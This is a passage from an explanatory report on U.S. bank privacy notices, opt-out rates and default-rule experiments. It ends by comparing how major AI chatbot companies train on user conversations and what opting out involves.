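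The most important design choice was to list all seven reasons for which any bank may share data, next to what the particular bank does. Designers call this a whole-to-part design. If a notice lists only one bank's practices, a reader new to the subject can't tell whether that bank shares a lot or a little. In the last three cities, the designers also tested a prose version with the same information, and people found it harder to compare banks that way.

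The designers also had to inform people about sharing without steering them toward or away from opting out, so they avoided provocative words and marketing techniques. They also left out topics that might alarm people, such as identity theft.

It is reasonable to require a government form to be neutral, since some customers don't mind having their information shared or want the offers that come with it. But neutrality made the form less likely to catch anyone's attention. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Financial Privacy Notices* pointed out that companies print words such as "Urgent" on the envelope when they want people to open a letter. The Kleimann project could not find out whether doing the same with privacy notices would get more people to read them.

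### The test in shopping malls

Interviews with 66 people can reveal that a form is confusing but not how much better the public would do with a new one, so the agencies commissioned a larger test. In March and April 2008, interviewers questioned 1,032 adults in shopping malls in five cities. Alan Levy, a government scientist who had worked on the Nutrition Facts panel for food, and Manoj Hastak, a marketing professor, analyzed the answers.

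Levy and Hastak (2008), in *Consumer Comprehension of Financial Privacy Notices*, compared four styles of notice:

- **Table:** a slightly revised version of the Kleimann prototype
- **Prose:** the same notice with a bulleted list in place of the table
- **Current:** a composite of the notices that banks were sending at the time
- **Sample clauses:** a short notice consisting only of the regulators' standard wording

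Each person saw only one style of notice, for three fictional banks. Mars Bank shared the least and offered no opt-outs. Neptune Bank shared the most and offered the most opt-outs. Even if a customer used all of those opt-outs, Neptune would still share more about them than the other two banks would. Mercury Bank was in between.

The interviewer gave each person two banks' notices to read, then asked them to choose a bank, assuming both offered identical products and interest rates, and to explain the choice. The interviewer then asked four factual questions: which bank collected more information, which shared more, which offered an opt-out, and which would share more after the customer had used every opt-out. The interviewer then swapped one notice for the third bank's and repeated all the questions. People had the notices in front of them throughout.

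For the factual questions, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and "don't know" scored zero. Levy and Hastak added the points from the two pairs, so a score of 2 means everyone was right both times, and a negative score means there were more wrong answers than right ones.

| Measure | Table | Prose | Current | Sample clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the bank that shares less and gave a correct reason, first pair | 40.6% | 21.1% | 12.0% | 25.9% |
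| The same, second pair | 37.0% | 24.9% | 10.9% | 26.6% |
| Which bank collects more? (−2 to 2) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Which bank shares more? (−2 to 2) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Which bank offers an opt-out? (−2 to 2) | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Which bank shares more after all opt-outs? (−2 to 2) | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Named the ways to opt out (average for phone and website) | 58.2% | 59.4% | 63.4% | 76.3% |

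People who saw the table were more than three times as likely as those who saw a current notice to choose the bank that shared less and give a correct reason. The table also did much better than the prose version of the same facts, so the gain came from the format. About 30% of people who saw the current notice in the first round explained their choice with something that wasn't in the notice, such as lower interest rates.

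Even with the table, about six in ten people did not choose the lower-sharing bank for a correct reason. Not all of them misunderstood the notice. Almost one in five had no preference, which is sensible for someone who doesn't care about data sharing. But results were also mixed on the factual questions, which have right answers regardless of preference.

The hardest question was which bank would share more after the customer had opted out of everything possible, because people had to work out from each notice what sharing would remain. Random guessing among the three answers (one bank, the other bank or "equally") would score about −0.7 on average. People who read the prose and sample-clause notices scored little better than that, and those who read the current notice scored worse. Those who read the table scored best, at −0.1, but still gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones.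 Many people therefore couldn't tell how much protection an opt-out would give them, even when they had the notices in front of them and an interviewer was asking.

Some people seem to have chosen Neptune or Mercury because those banks offered more opt-outs. Depending on the notice and the round, between 5% and 13% chose the higher-sharing bank and correctly gave its opt-outs as the reason. Only 17% of them liked the idea of banks sharing their data with nonaffiliates, compared with 32% of the others who chose a higher-sharing bank. One would expect more of them to like it if they had understood that they were choosing more sharing. Levy and Hastak suspect that they mistook more opt-outs for less sharing. Under the GLBA, more opt-outs can mean more sharing, because a bank that shares very little may have no opt-outs to offer.

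People with the table notice did badly on one of the simpler questions: which bank lets customers "limit or opt out of" sharing. Nearly all the errors involved Mars, which had no opt-out. Levy and Hastak blame the question, because people may have thought that choosing a bank that shares little was itself a way to limit sharing. They add that the two Kleimann notices couldn't clear up the confusion because they didn't use the term "opt-out" in the body. This is plausible, but the question's wording doesn't explain all of the confusion. When people explained their choice of bank in their own words, before they heard that question, those with the Kleimann notices were also more than twice as likely to say a bank had opt-outs it didn't have, although only about 5% did so.

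The sample-clause notice, which was often less than half as long as the others, worked best for finding out how to opt out. With the table notice, a third of people didn't mention the phone number. Some may have stopped after naming the website, since the interviewer didn't prompt them for more. Still, it seems that the features that help people compare banks also make the notice longer, and that people miss things in a longer notice.

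People generally rated all four notice styles positively, and about equally easy to read and understand, but their actual understanding differed greatly between styles. This casts doubt on the securities industry's finding that 84% of readers understood their notices in 2001, because that poll relied on people's own judgment of whether they understood.

Loretta Garrison of the Federal Trade Commission later wrote up the project with Levy, Hastak, Susan Kleimann and others in *Designing Evidence-Based Disclosures* (2012). They had run the project and used the same tests, so the article is not an independent check on the results.

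### Would anyone read the form at home?

The mall test showed that some people can find facts in a notice when an interviewer asks for them, and that a table helps people compare two banks. It couldn't show whether customers would read the notice at home, because the interviewer told everyone to read it. Participants in the Kleimann focus groups had said they threw their notices away.

Comparing banks is also harder outside the mall test. A bank only has to provide its notice by the time the customer relationship begins, so a customer who wants to compare several banks has to find the other notices. In the test, the interviewer laid two notices side by side and removed every other difference between the banks. Real customers also care about fees, interest rates and branches, and may care much less about privacy.

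Regulators often test disclosures in this way. Hogarth and Merry (2011), in *Designing Disclosures to Inform Consumer Financial Decisionmaking*, explain that the Federal Reserve developed its financial disclosures with research in "controlled environments". Such tests are good for choosing between drafts, but Talia Gillis, then a doctoral student at Harvard, questioned whether they justify requiring the disclosure in the first place. In a paper whose abstract appears on the blog of the consumer group Public Citizen, she argued that if the testing method is misguided, so is the case for the disclosure.

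In a field trial, savings account holders received disclosures in various formats to help them find a better account. MediaPost reports that the average disclosure raised the share who switched from 8.7% to only about 9.5%. A return form that customers just had to sign raised switching from 3% to 12%. The results suggest that making it easier to act can matter more than improving the explanation. These customers stood to earn more interest by switching, whereas the benefit of reading a privacy notice is much vaguer.

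### An experiment on simpler privacy disclosures

Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton, law professors at the University of Chicago, tested whether simpler privacy disclosures would change what people do. They ran an online survey about risky sexual behavior and presented it as supporting the development of treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before the questions, each respondent saw one of several randomly assigned versions of a privacy disclosure.

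The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes six versions of the same privacy policy, which differed in how closely they followed recommended practices such as clear titles, concrete examples and readable type. A control group saw a blank screen. The researchers also tried a short warning box. Ben-Shahar (2017) compares it to the Nutrition Facts box on food in his testimony to Congress, *The Failure of Transparency*.

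*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested whether simplifying a deliberately alarming privacy policy changed how people responded to it. The clearest version said outright that the researchers would sell people's data, give it to insurance companies and not keep it secure. Simplification had little or no effect on how well people understood the disclosure, how much they revealed, or what rights they thought they had. People were satisfied with the policy, as was the group that had seen a blank screen.

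Ben-Shahar had already written a book arguing that mandatory disclosure fails, and the two researchers worried that readers would distrust a result that agreed with it. So they circulated a draft of the paper, with its design and predictions, before they had any data. This gives readers less reason to suspect that they adjusted the analysis to get the answer they expected.

This result seems to contradict Levy and Hastak's finding that format made a large difference to understanding. The difference is probably due to attention. Participants in the mall study were asked to read the notice, whereas those in the online survey had to get past the disclosure to reach their task, much as people do when they open an account. Ben-Shahar believes that the survey participants didn't read it, in which case a better layout couldn't have helped them.

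The experiment doesn't settle how well the bank form works, though. Respondents had only one policy, while the main strength of the Kleimann table is in comparing banks. The experiment measured whether people would withhold answers, but bank customers usually can't withhold account data and can only limit some of its later uses. People may also have trusted a medical survey more than they would trust a company with something to sell.

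Even people who read a privacy policy closely may not rely on its wording. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans excerpts from policies on Google's automated analysis of email and Facebook's use of facial recognition. Some people saw vague older wording and others saw explicit newer wording. They appeared to read the excerpts closely, but the wording made no measurable difference to whether they thought they had agreed to the practice. Many considered the practices highly intrusive and still believed that they had authorized them. Strahilevitz concluded that ordinary readers rely on their experience and prior beliefs where a lawyer would look at the text. The focus group members who assumed that all banks had the same policy were doing something similar.

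### Readers other than customers

A standard form can be useful even if few customers read it, because journalists, regulators, researchers and comparison sites can read it and tell customers what they find.

People were already using the notices in this way in 2001. Staff at the New York affiliate of USAction, a campaign group, read the notices of the 15 banks that had issued the most credit cards, more than 116 million in total. They had to go through each notice separately, and one bank did not make its notice public. Once banks had a common table, Cranor's team could use software to do the same for thousands of notices.

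The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's experience also supports this argument, since most of the people who contacted it did so because of news reports. Friery and Givens judged that the news media had done more than anyone else to draw attention to the notices. A reporter who reads one notice can inform far more customers than the bank's mailing does.

Ben-Shahar told Congress that simpler disclosures wouldn't change how consumers or companies behave. His experiment supports only the claim about consumers, since it didn't involve companies, journalists or regulators. Journalists and regulators who read a bank's privacy form can only use what it contains, and the bank doesn't have to name its marketing partners there. A customer who hears on the news that their bank shares data with outside marketers still has to contact the bank to stop the sharing.

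## How many people opt out, and does the default decide it?

Few bank customers opted out when the first privacy notices arrived in 2001. The figure usually cited is 5% or less. Economists who doubted the need for stricter rules took this as a sign that customers didn't mind banks sharing their information, while consumer groups blamed the notices for the low rate.

### Where the 5% figure comes from

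American Banker was one of the first publications to print the 5% figure, on July 10, 2001, nine days after the compliance deadline. Its reporter called it the "unofficial industry figure" and a preliminary estimate, and named no survey or bank as its source. Agnes Bundy Scanlan, FleetBoston's chief privacy officer, told the newspaper only that the response seemed low, based on what she heard from peers and regulators.

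Other writers then repeated the number. Lacker's essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, *The Economics of Financial Privacy* (2001), cited American Banker for it. Friery and Givens relied on news reports in December 2001. In March 2002, the National Association of Attorneys General cited industry surveys when it complained that only 5% of the millions of people who received notices had opted out, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Privacy Notices Need to Be Clear, Short, State AGs Say* (2002). Much of the agreement among these sources could come from a single informal estimate.

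The few counts from individual institutions are lower. Bankers' Hotline reported in August 2001 that the Motorola Employees Credit Union had mailed 54,000 notices and received a little over 100 responses, or 0.2%. The National Bank of Arizona mailed 45,000 and heard from several hundred people, or around 1%, some of whom may only have had a question. Lacker also cites a November 2001 survey of savings banks in which more than half had an opt-out rate of 1% or less.

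In 2004 Jay Cochran of the Mercatus Center, which is generally skeptical of regulation, wrote in the magazine *Regulation* that opt-out rates ran "well below five percent and often below one percent". His evidence was private conversations with people in the industry.

The base of the 5% figure is also unclear. Many of the notices contained no GLBA opt-out, because the institution didn't share data in a way that required one. FleetBoston was one such institution, and most calls to its privacy line were about the FCRA opt-out for affiliates. In the savings bank survey, fewer than a third of the banks needed to send opt-out notices. If half the people in a count had nothing to opt out of, an overall rate of 5% would mean 10% among those who had a choice. But a count that included FCRA requests would overstate the use of the GLBA opt-out.

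The early evidence supports an opt-out rate of a few percent at most, but not a more exact figure. The later audits by GAO and by Xian and colleagues show which banks offer an opt-out, but not how many customers use it. Regulation P doesn't require banks to publish how many customers opt out, so a better figure would have to come from the banks or their examiners.

### The argument that little is at stake

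Lacker, who was the Richmond Fed's research director, treated privacy as one feature of a bank account among others. Customers who value it should be willing to pay for it, perhaps by accepting a lower interest rate. A bank that profits from sharing data should be willing to pay customers for permission.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sharing a customer's data earns a bank $2 a year. Ann would pay $5 to prevent the sharing, and Ben would pay $1. Under an opt-out rule, the bank can offer each of them up to $2 not to opt out. Ben takes the money and Ann opts out. Under an opt-in rule, the bank can offer the same amount for agreeing, and again Ben accepts and Ann refuses. The bank shares only Ben's data under either rule.

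Lacker concluded that the choice between opt-out and opt-in doesn't matter as long as the market works fairly well. He thought that even without a rule, people like Ann would find a bank that let them refuse. His reasoning resembles that of the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining costs nothing, two parties will reach an efficient result whichever of them starts with the legal right.

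Banks didn't seem to pay customers to stay in, and Lacker took this to mean that the data was worth little to the banks. In early 2001, marketers could rent lists of people who had bought merchandise for 8 to 13 cents a name, and one large credit bureau's base prices started at 1.65 cents.

He interpreted the low opt-out rate in the same way, as a sign that most customers apparently valued their privacy less than the inconvenience of a phone call. Similar shares of households had joined the Direct Marketing Association's lists for avoiding advertising. The list for sales calls included 4.2% of households with a telephone, and the list for mail included 3.8% of all households.

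Lacker accepted that opt-in might protect more people than opt-out. But he thought that anyone who would neither opt out nor opt in must be nearly indifferent, so the default mattered little to them. He also thought that customers who were too lazy to act didn't value privacy much.

Cochran made a similar argument and added that people who already trust banks with their money would reasonably trust them with their data. But customers can't check where their data has gone the way they can check their balance. In a survey by the payments network Star Systems, which Bank Systems & Technology reported, 61% of consumers rated their institutions good or excellent at communicating privacy policies, but people can give a bank a good rating without having read its policy.

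Lacker's argument depends on opting out taking almost no effort. Calling a toll-free number or mailing a card is easy, but a customer first has to learn that the bank shares data, find the notice and work out what it means. According to Bankers' Hotline, the average consumer received ten notices in 2001. People who threw theirs away unread never weighed their privacy against the effort of a phone call. Nott (2004) concluded in *Financial Privacy*, an analysis for the Congressional Research Service, that economic theory favors opt-in when consumers have imperfect information.

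Customers also need to know which banks protect their data. James Chessen, the American Bankers Association's chief economist, acknowledged in American Banker that people seldom know whether their bank was the source of a marketer's offer. Lacker answered this kind of objection by arguing that a government ban on sharing would be just as hard to enforce. That is a fair point against a ban, but customers still can't reward a bank for restraint they can't see. Lacker's better evidence was that Capital One had advertised a credit card with "No Telemarketing", which suggests banks could compete at least on the visible effects of data sharing.

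The low price of the data also weakens the case against opt-in. If a customer's name is worth about ten cents, a bank loses little by having to ask before sharing it. Yet financial companies fought opt-in rules hard, which suggests they expected the default to matter. Lacker ended his essay puzzled that the issue was so controversial when so few people took simple steps to stop the sharing.

### The argument that customers never got that far

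Friery and Givens concluded that the low rate reflected people's lack of knowledge about data sharing rather than their approval of it. Some people who wrote to them had understood the notice and still struggled to opt out. One called their bank and ended up with its MasterCard department, which offered to sell them a privacy service for about $50 a year. Another called a credit card company's opt-out number and learned they could opt out only by letter. These accounts don't show how common such problems were.

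Problems like these benefit a bank that shares data, because under opt-out it can treat everyone who gives up as if they had no objection. Sovern (1999) had already argued in *Opting In, Opting Out, or No Options at All* that businesses have the incentive and the ability to make it harder for consumers to protect their privacy, and that some marketers do so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2002) and other consumer groups made the same point about the GLBA in joint comments to the Treasury, writing that under opt-out, "effective privacy notices are contrary to industry interests." They noted that banks almost always put the right to opt out at the end of the notice.

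Janger and Schwartz (2002), in *The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, Information Privacy, and the Limits of Default Rules*, applied the theory of default rules in contract law. Lawmakers can set a default that the better-informed party dislikes, so that it has to explain itself to get different terms. Opt-in is such a default for a bank, which must get the customer's attention and make a case for sharing. The GLBA instead leaves it to the customer, who knows much less about the sharing, to act first. The bank therefore does better if the customer never starts bargaining, whereas Lacker assumed that the two sides would bargain.

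The evidence that banks had this incentive is stronger than the evidence that they acted on it. FleetBoston's Scanlan said that many institutions had tested their notices in focus groups, and regulators had written some of the confusing language themselves. But a bank could end up with a low opt-out rate without deliberately obstructing anyone. It could send a dull notice that met the legal requirements and have no reason to spend money on a better one.

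Minnesota's attorney general, Mike Hatch, said that the failure of notice and opt-out "has been thoroughly documented", according to ThinkAdvisor (2002). Studies had found the notices hard to read, and industry estimates suggested that few people opted out. Neither the studies nor the estimates showed how many customers would have opted out if they had understood their choice.

### Why the opt-out rate can't settle the argument

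An invented example shows how both explanations can produce exactly the same rate. Each of these two banks has 1,000 customers.

| Step | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Object to the sharing | 600 (60%) | 45 (4.5%) |
| Object and notice the opt-out | 180 (30% of objectors) | 45 (all) |
| Also understand it | 90 (half of those who notice) | 45 (all) |
| Also act on it | 45 (half of those who understand) | 45 (all) |
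| Opt-out rate | 4.5% | 4.5% |

At Bank B, everyone who objects has opted out, so the notice has worked. Bank A still shares the data of 555 people who object. An outsider who sees only the 4.5% opt-out rate can't tell the two banks apart. The same problem arises with any opt-out, including a training opt-out in an AI chat service.

If opting out became so easy that everyone who understood it did it, Bank A's opt-out rate would double to 9%, while Bank B's would stay at 4.5%. If the banks had to ask permission first, all 600 objectors at Bank A could get what they want by doing nothing. Better evidence therefore comes from cases where the default or the effort required changed but people's wishes probably did not.

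### What experiments on defaults found

In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked 277 members of an online panel for permission to contact them about more health surveys. Some saw an empty box marked "Notify me about more health surveys", and 48.2% of them agreed by ticking it. Others saw an empty box marked "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", and only 3.7% of them ticked it, so the other 96.3% counted as agreeing.

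The two boxes differed in both wording and default. To separate these effects, the researchers showed other people the same boxes already ticked. They then ran a second experiment with 235 people, using "Yes" and "No" buttons. Some people saw one button already selected, and others saw neither selected.

*Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated the button experiment with 1,920 Americans. The table gives the percentage who agreed to be contacted in each version.

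| Study and wording | Default is no contact | No default | Default is contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, box: "Notify me" | 48.2% | not tested | 73.8% |
| Johnson and colleagues, box: "Do NOT notify me" | 69.2% | not tested | 96.3% |
| Johnson and colleagues, buttons: "Notify me" | 59.9% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Johnson and colleagues, buttons: "Do NOT notify me" | 44.2% | 70.8% | 76.9% |
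| Chandrashekar and colleagues, buttons: "Notify me" | 88.6% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, buttons: "Do NOT notify me" | 33.6% | 25.3% | 27.6% |

In the original experiments, changing only the default moved agreement by 26 to 33 percentage points. This effect is large, but much smaller than the 48-point gap between the two empty boxes. The wording accounted for about half of that gap.

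The replication found no overall default effect. About 61% agreed whether they had to opt in or opt out. The wording made a large difference, with 91.7% agreeing when the question said "Notify me" and only 28.9% when it said "Do NOT notify me". Many of those who refused under the negative wording probably did so by mistake, clicking "Yes" without noticing the word "NOT".

Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that the original button experiment had only about 39 people in each group, so the default effect it found could have been exaggerated or due to chance. But their participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who are paid to do small online tasks. More surveys may have meant more income for them, and a default is unlikely to sway people who know what they want. They also didn't repeat the tick-box experiment, where doing nothing had the most obvious effect.

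The same study did confirm a default effect for organ donation. When people imagined moving to a new state, 73.5% chose to be donors if that was the default, compared with 62.5% if it wasn't. In the original 2003 experiment by Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, the figures were 82% and 42%. Defaults seem to influence people, but some of the famous results probably overstate how much.

Defaults can also matter when money is at stake. New Jersey and Pennsylvania once offered drivers a similar choice, worth hundreds of dollars, between cheaper car insurance and a fuller right to sue after an accident. In New Jersey, the cheaper policy was the default, and about 20% of drivers paid extra for the fuller right. In Pennsylvania, the fuller right was the default, and 75% kept it. Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, but differences in what they wanted are unlikely to explain the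 whole 55-point gap.

None of these choices closely resembles the one in a bank notice. The survey participants were all shown the question, whereas many bank customers never saw theirs. The default may therefore have more influence at a bank, because people who don't notice a choice always get the default. The subject was also different, and Johnson and colleagues cautioned that their participants generally liked taking surveys and that it remained to be seen whether the results applied to privacy.

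### What happened when states required consent

North Dakota's voters had to choose between opt-in and opt-out rules for bank data. The state had an opt-in rule before the GLBA (Friery 2002, *North Dakota Votes for Opt-In Financial Privacy*). In 2001 the legislature replaced it with an opt-out law like the federal one. Opponents forced a referendum, and on June 11, 2002, voters rejected the new law by 87,446 to 31,805, or 73% to 27%, according to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Financial Information Disclosure*. Banks then needed customers' written permission to share their data. The Minneapolis Fed reported that voters chose opt-in despite warnings from financial firms that it could seriously harm the firms' business.

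Fewer than 27% of the state's 481,351 voting-age residents voted in the election, according to ThinkAdvisor's *N.D. Voters Kill Opt-Out Info-Sharing Law* (2002), so the 73% may not represent the whole population. But 18% of all voting-age residents voted against the opt-out law. Even if no nonvoters objected to the law, that is more than three times the share of bank customers who reportedly opted out.

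Voting differs from opting out in several ways. One vote covered every bank in the state, and many people were at the polls anyway to vote in the primaries. Voters could support opt-in as a principle, or to protect other people, without caring much about their own data. Lacker was skeptical of surveys because respondents seldom have to consider what they would give up to get what they say they want, and he could have made the same objection to a referendum. Some voters may have been confused, since they had to vote "no" to get rid of the opt-out law. The result is good evidence that many North Dakotans preferred an opt-in rule, but it doesn't show how many would have refused a particular bank's request.

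California and Vermont also require consent for some sharing. California passed its law in 2003, two years after the first federal notices. Banks that promise Californians extra limits don't disclose in their notices how many customers have given permission, or whether the bank ever asks for it. These laws therefore provide evidence mainly about what banks do rather than what customers choose.

That evidence is hard to reconcile with Lacker's theory. If the default didn't matter, banks would pay willing Californians to opt in and would share about as much data there as elsewhere. Instead, many of their notices describe one practice for California and another for the rest of the country. Lacker could answer that the data isn't valuable enough for banks to ask for it. But then the default does decide what happens to the data, even if he is right that little money depends on it.

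### When refusing became easier

The National Do Not Call Registry made it easier to refuse telemarketing calls but kept the default, so telemarketers may still call anyone who hasn't signed up. The Federal Trade Commission opened the registry in June 2003 and let people join online or by phone. People registered more than 10 million numbers in the first four days and about 50 million by early October. The registry now holds more than 250 million numbers.

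Two years earlier, Lacker had treated the Direct Marketing Association's list as evidence that few people minded sales calls enough to act. The list had 4.2 million participants, or 4.2% of households with a telephone. The registry attracted about 12 times as many numbers within a few months. Some households registered more than one number, but that can't explain so large an increase. People had probably not come to hate sales calls so quickly, so most of those who minded them hadn't joined the earlier list, and many had probably never heard of it.

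This is strong evidence that a low opt-out rate doesn't necessarily mean people don't care. But the registry had advantages that a bank notice lacks. It covered most telemarketers with one request, received wide publicity, and was backed by government penalties. People also knew what they were trying to stop, because they kept getting the calls. Bank data sharing is mostly invisible to customers, so a single registry for bank opt-outs might attract fewer people than the telemarketing registry did, though probably still more than separate requests to each bank.

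In April 2021, Apple simultaneously changed the default and how people are asked about tracking. iPhone apps must now get permission before they track a person across other companies' apps and websites. People choose between two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". Before then, apps could generally track people who hadn't found and changed a setting.

Estimates of how many people agree vary widely. In the first weeks, the analytics company Flurry put the share at about 4% of users in the United States and 12% worldwide. AppsFlyer, another analytics company, reported around 40%, which still means most people refused. Much of the difference comes from whether the companies counted people who had set their phones to refuse all such requests and so never saw the box.

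Inertia can't easily explain these refusals, because someone who sees the box has to press one of two buttons, and both take a single tap. But Apple wrote the heading, and an advertiser would not have chosen the word "track". The request also interrupts people while they're trying to use an app and gives them little reason to agree. More customers might agree to similar sharing if a bank asked whether it could "send you offers from our partners".

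### Inertia under opt-in

A low opt-in rate can mislead in the same way as a low opt-out rate. Suppose Bank A from the invented example switches to opt-in, and the 400 customers who don't object are all willing to agree. If they notice, understand and act at the same rates as the objectors did, only 30 of them will opt in. The bank would then report that 97% of its customers had withheld permission, although 40% were willing to give it.

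Johnson and colleagues found some evidence of this. When their "Notify me" question had no default, 88.5% agreed, but only 59.9% did when "No" was already selected. The opt-in version understated how many people wanted the surveys. ITIF's *The Economics of “Opt-Out” Versus “Opt-In” Privacy Rules* (2017), a think tank's defense of opt-out, argues that the evidence favors opt-out in most cases. If most people are willing to share and the sharing benefits them, an opt-in rule wastes some of that benefit.

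The two errors have different consequences, however. Under opt-in, people who stay out through inertia miss some offers and the bank loses some revenue, but the bank can ask them again. When inertia keeps people in under opt-out, the bank passes on their data against their wishes, and they can't get it back. The bank also has no reason to correct the mistake. Which error is worse depends on how many people object and how much they would mind, and neither can be inferred from the default.

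Companies can also overcome an opt-in default if they have enough to gain. In *When Nudges Fail*, Willis (2013) studied a federal rule that stops banks from charging overdraft fees on cash machine withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases unless the customer has agreed to overdraft coverage. Banks mailed customers stamped reply cards, let them agree by pressing a button on a cash machine, and phoned those who often overdrew. Some banks made customers accept or decline coverage before they could use online banking.

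Banks kept marketing overdraft coverage to people until they agreed to it. In one survey, almost half of those who had accepted coverage said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Sixty percent said they wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, but no such fee existed. In a 2012 survey of people who had paid an overdraft fee under this kind of coverage in the past year, more than half didn't believe they had ever agreed to it.

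An opt-in rule for data could fail in the same way, and Willis doubts that protective defaults work against determined companies without further regulation of their conduct. But banks had unusually strong reasons to get around the overdraft rule. In 2011 the average fee was between $30 and $35, and a customer who often overdrew could pay it many times a year. A bank that could rent out a customer's name for about ten cents has much less reason to keep asking that customer to opt in to data sharing.

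## What do AI services say about training on conversations, and what does opting out do?

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained its models on conversations with its chatbot, Claude, only if the user had opted in. It then began training on conversations by default, as the other large US developers apparently already did.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Together, these companies have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market, by some estimates. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other documents that covered the chatbot. They also opened an account with each service to see which policies a new user would come across. They labeled the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories taken mostly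 from the California Consumer Privacy Act and some they added for AI training.

The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on conversations by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policies didn't mention AI training. For Amazon, the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that the company may review and keep what users enter to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table, however, lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified".

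Other companies were vague too. They often wrote that they "may" or "could" use conversations for training, which might mean they do it every day or just want to keep the option open. King and colleagues treated this wording as a yes unless the company ruled the practice out. That makes sense for a user deciding what to type, though it may overstate how much training happens. The bank model form likewise counts a reserved right as a "yes".

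Users would also have had trouble finding all the terms. For OpenAI, the researchers had to read the main privacy policy, an addendum on data processing and four help pages. For nearly every company, they found practices in the secondary documents that the main policy left out. Most companies email customers about major changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the secondary documents. Some of the secondary pages were easier to understand, and a few companies linked to them from the chat window, where users are more likely to notice them. Bank customers can also miss data sharing that their bank discloses only in its website policy, but they can at least start from one document in a standard format.

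Even the researchers sometimes described the policies inconsistently. They write that Google gives no clear way to opt out, but their table lists one. They also write that OpenAI may train on uploaded files, but the table has "Not Specified". These could be slips, or they could reflect how hard the policies are to interpret.

Some companies reserved the right to train on more than conversations. Microsoft listed activity on Bing, MSN and its ads. Meta listed posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. Only Microsoft said it removes details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses from conversations before training.

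The companies also differed in how they treated teenagers' conversations. Google said it trains on the conversations of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opt in, and Microsoft said it doesn't train on data from logged-in users under 18. Anthropic doesn't accept users under 18 but doesn't verify age at sign-up. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI let teenagers have accounts and didn't mention treating their data differently, so King and colleagues infer that they probably train on teenagers' conversations by default.

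### Current practice

In the fall of 2026, most major chatbots still used consumer conversations for training by default, according to Barrett's Scripps News report, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published a guide for people who want to refuse, *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026).

The table below shows the arrangements at seven companies, including xAI, which King and colleagues didn't cover. The OpenAI entries come mainly from the company's help pages, including *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Most of the others come from an undated comparison by Tom's Guide, a consumer technology site. The Amazon entries and many of the retention periods come from King and colleagues, so they date from 2025. A dash means the information isn't in these sources.

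| Company and service | Consumer default | Where the opt-out is | What the user loses | Retention period | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Trains | Settings > Data Controls, or the online privacy portal | Nothing reported; chat history stays | Indefinite for some chats; 30 days for Temporary Chats | No training unless they opt in |
| Google (Gemini) | Trains | Gemini Apps Activity | Saved history and some personalization | 18 months by default, or 3 or 36 by choice; three years for chats that a person has reviewed | — |
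| Anthropic (Claude) | Trains | Settings > Privacy | Nothing reported | Up to five years with training on; 30 days with it off | No training by default |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Trains | Profile > Privacy > Training on conversation activity | Nothing reported | 30 days for uploaded files; — for chats | No training of foundation models on work or school data |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Trains | No simple opt-out in the US; objection form in the EU and UK | — | No fixed limit | — |
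| Amazon (Nova) | Probably trains | None described | — | Indefinite | — |
| xAI (Grok) | Trains | One setting in Grok and another in X | Nothing reported | About 30 days for Private Chats; — for others | — |

Some of this differs from what King and colleagues found. Google's opt-out is now fairly easy to find, according to Tom's Guide. OpenAI now says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but unlike Microsoft, it doesn't list what it removes. OpenAI also says on its help page that it may train on conversations that users rate, where King and colleagues had marked its policies "Not Specified".

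Meta AI's training on US users' conversations resembles joint marketing at most banks, in that the company discloses the practice but gives users no simple way to refuse. Tom's Guide reports that US users can only submit a form meant for cases where their personal data has appeared in an AI reply, and Meta doesn't promise to act on it. Since late 2025, Meta has also used conversations with its AI to target ads, and users can't opt out.

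xAI trains Grok on public posts, likes and other activity on the social network X, even if the person has never opened the chatbot. Someone who wants to stop both kinds of training has to change one setting in Grok and another in X.

Google users can opt out of training by turning off Gemini Apps Activity, but this also removes their saved chat history. OpenAI used to tie training to chat history in a similar way. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI separated them, so that users could stop training in the app's settings and keep their history. Before that, they had to file a request on the privacy portal to do this. When a company ties the two together, some people will accept training just to keep their old conversations, so a low opt-out rate is even weaker evidence about whether users object to training.

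AI companies also choose how to describe the setting, whereas the designers of the bank form had to avoid steering people in either direction. OpenAI calls its switch "Improve the model for everyone", and Anthropic's is "Improve Claude for everyone". King and colleagues argue that OpenAI's wording is designed to make people feel guilty about refusing, though they didn't test its effect on users. Better data probably does improve the model, but the wording mentions only the benefit.

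### Why businesses get a different default

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft keep business customers' conversations out of training by default. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system because consumers have to act to get the protection that businesses receive automatically.

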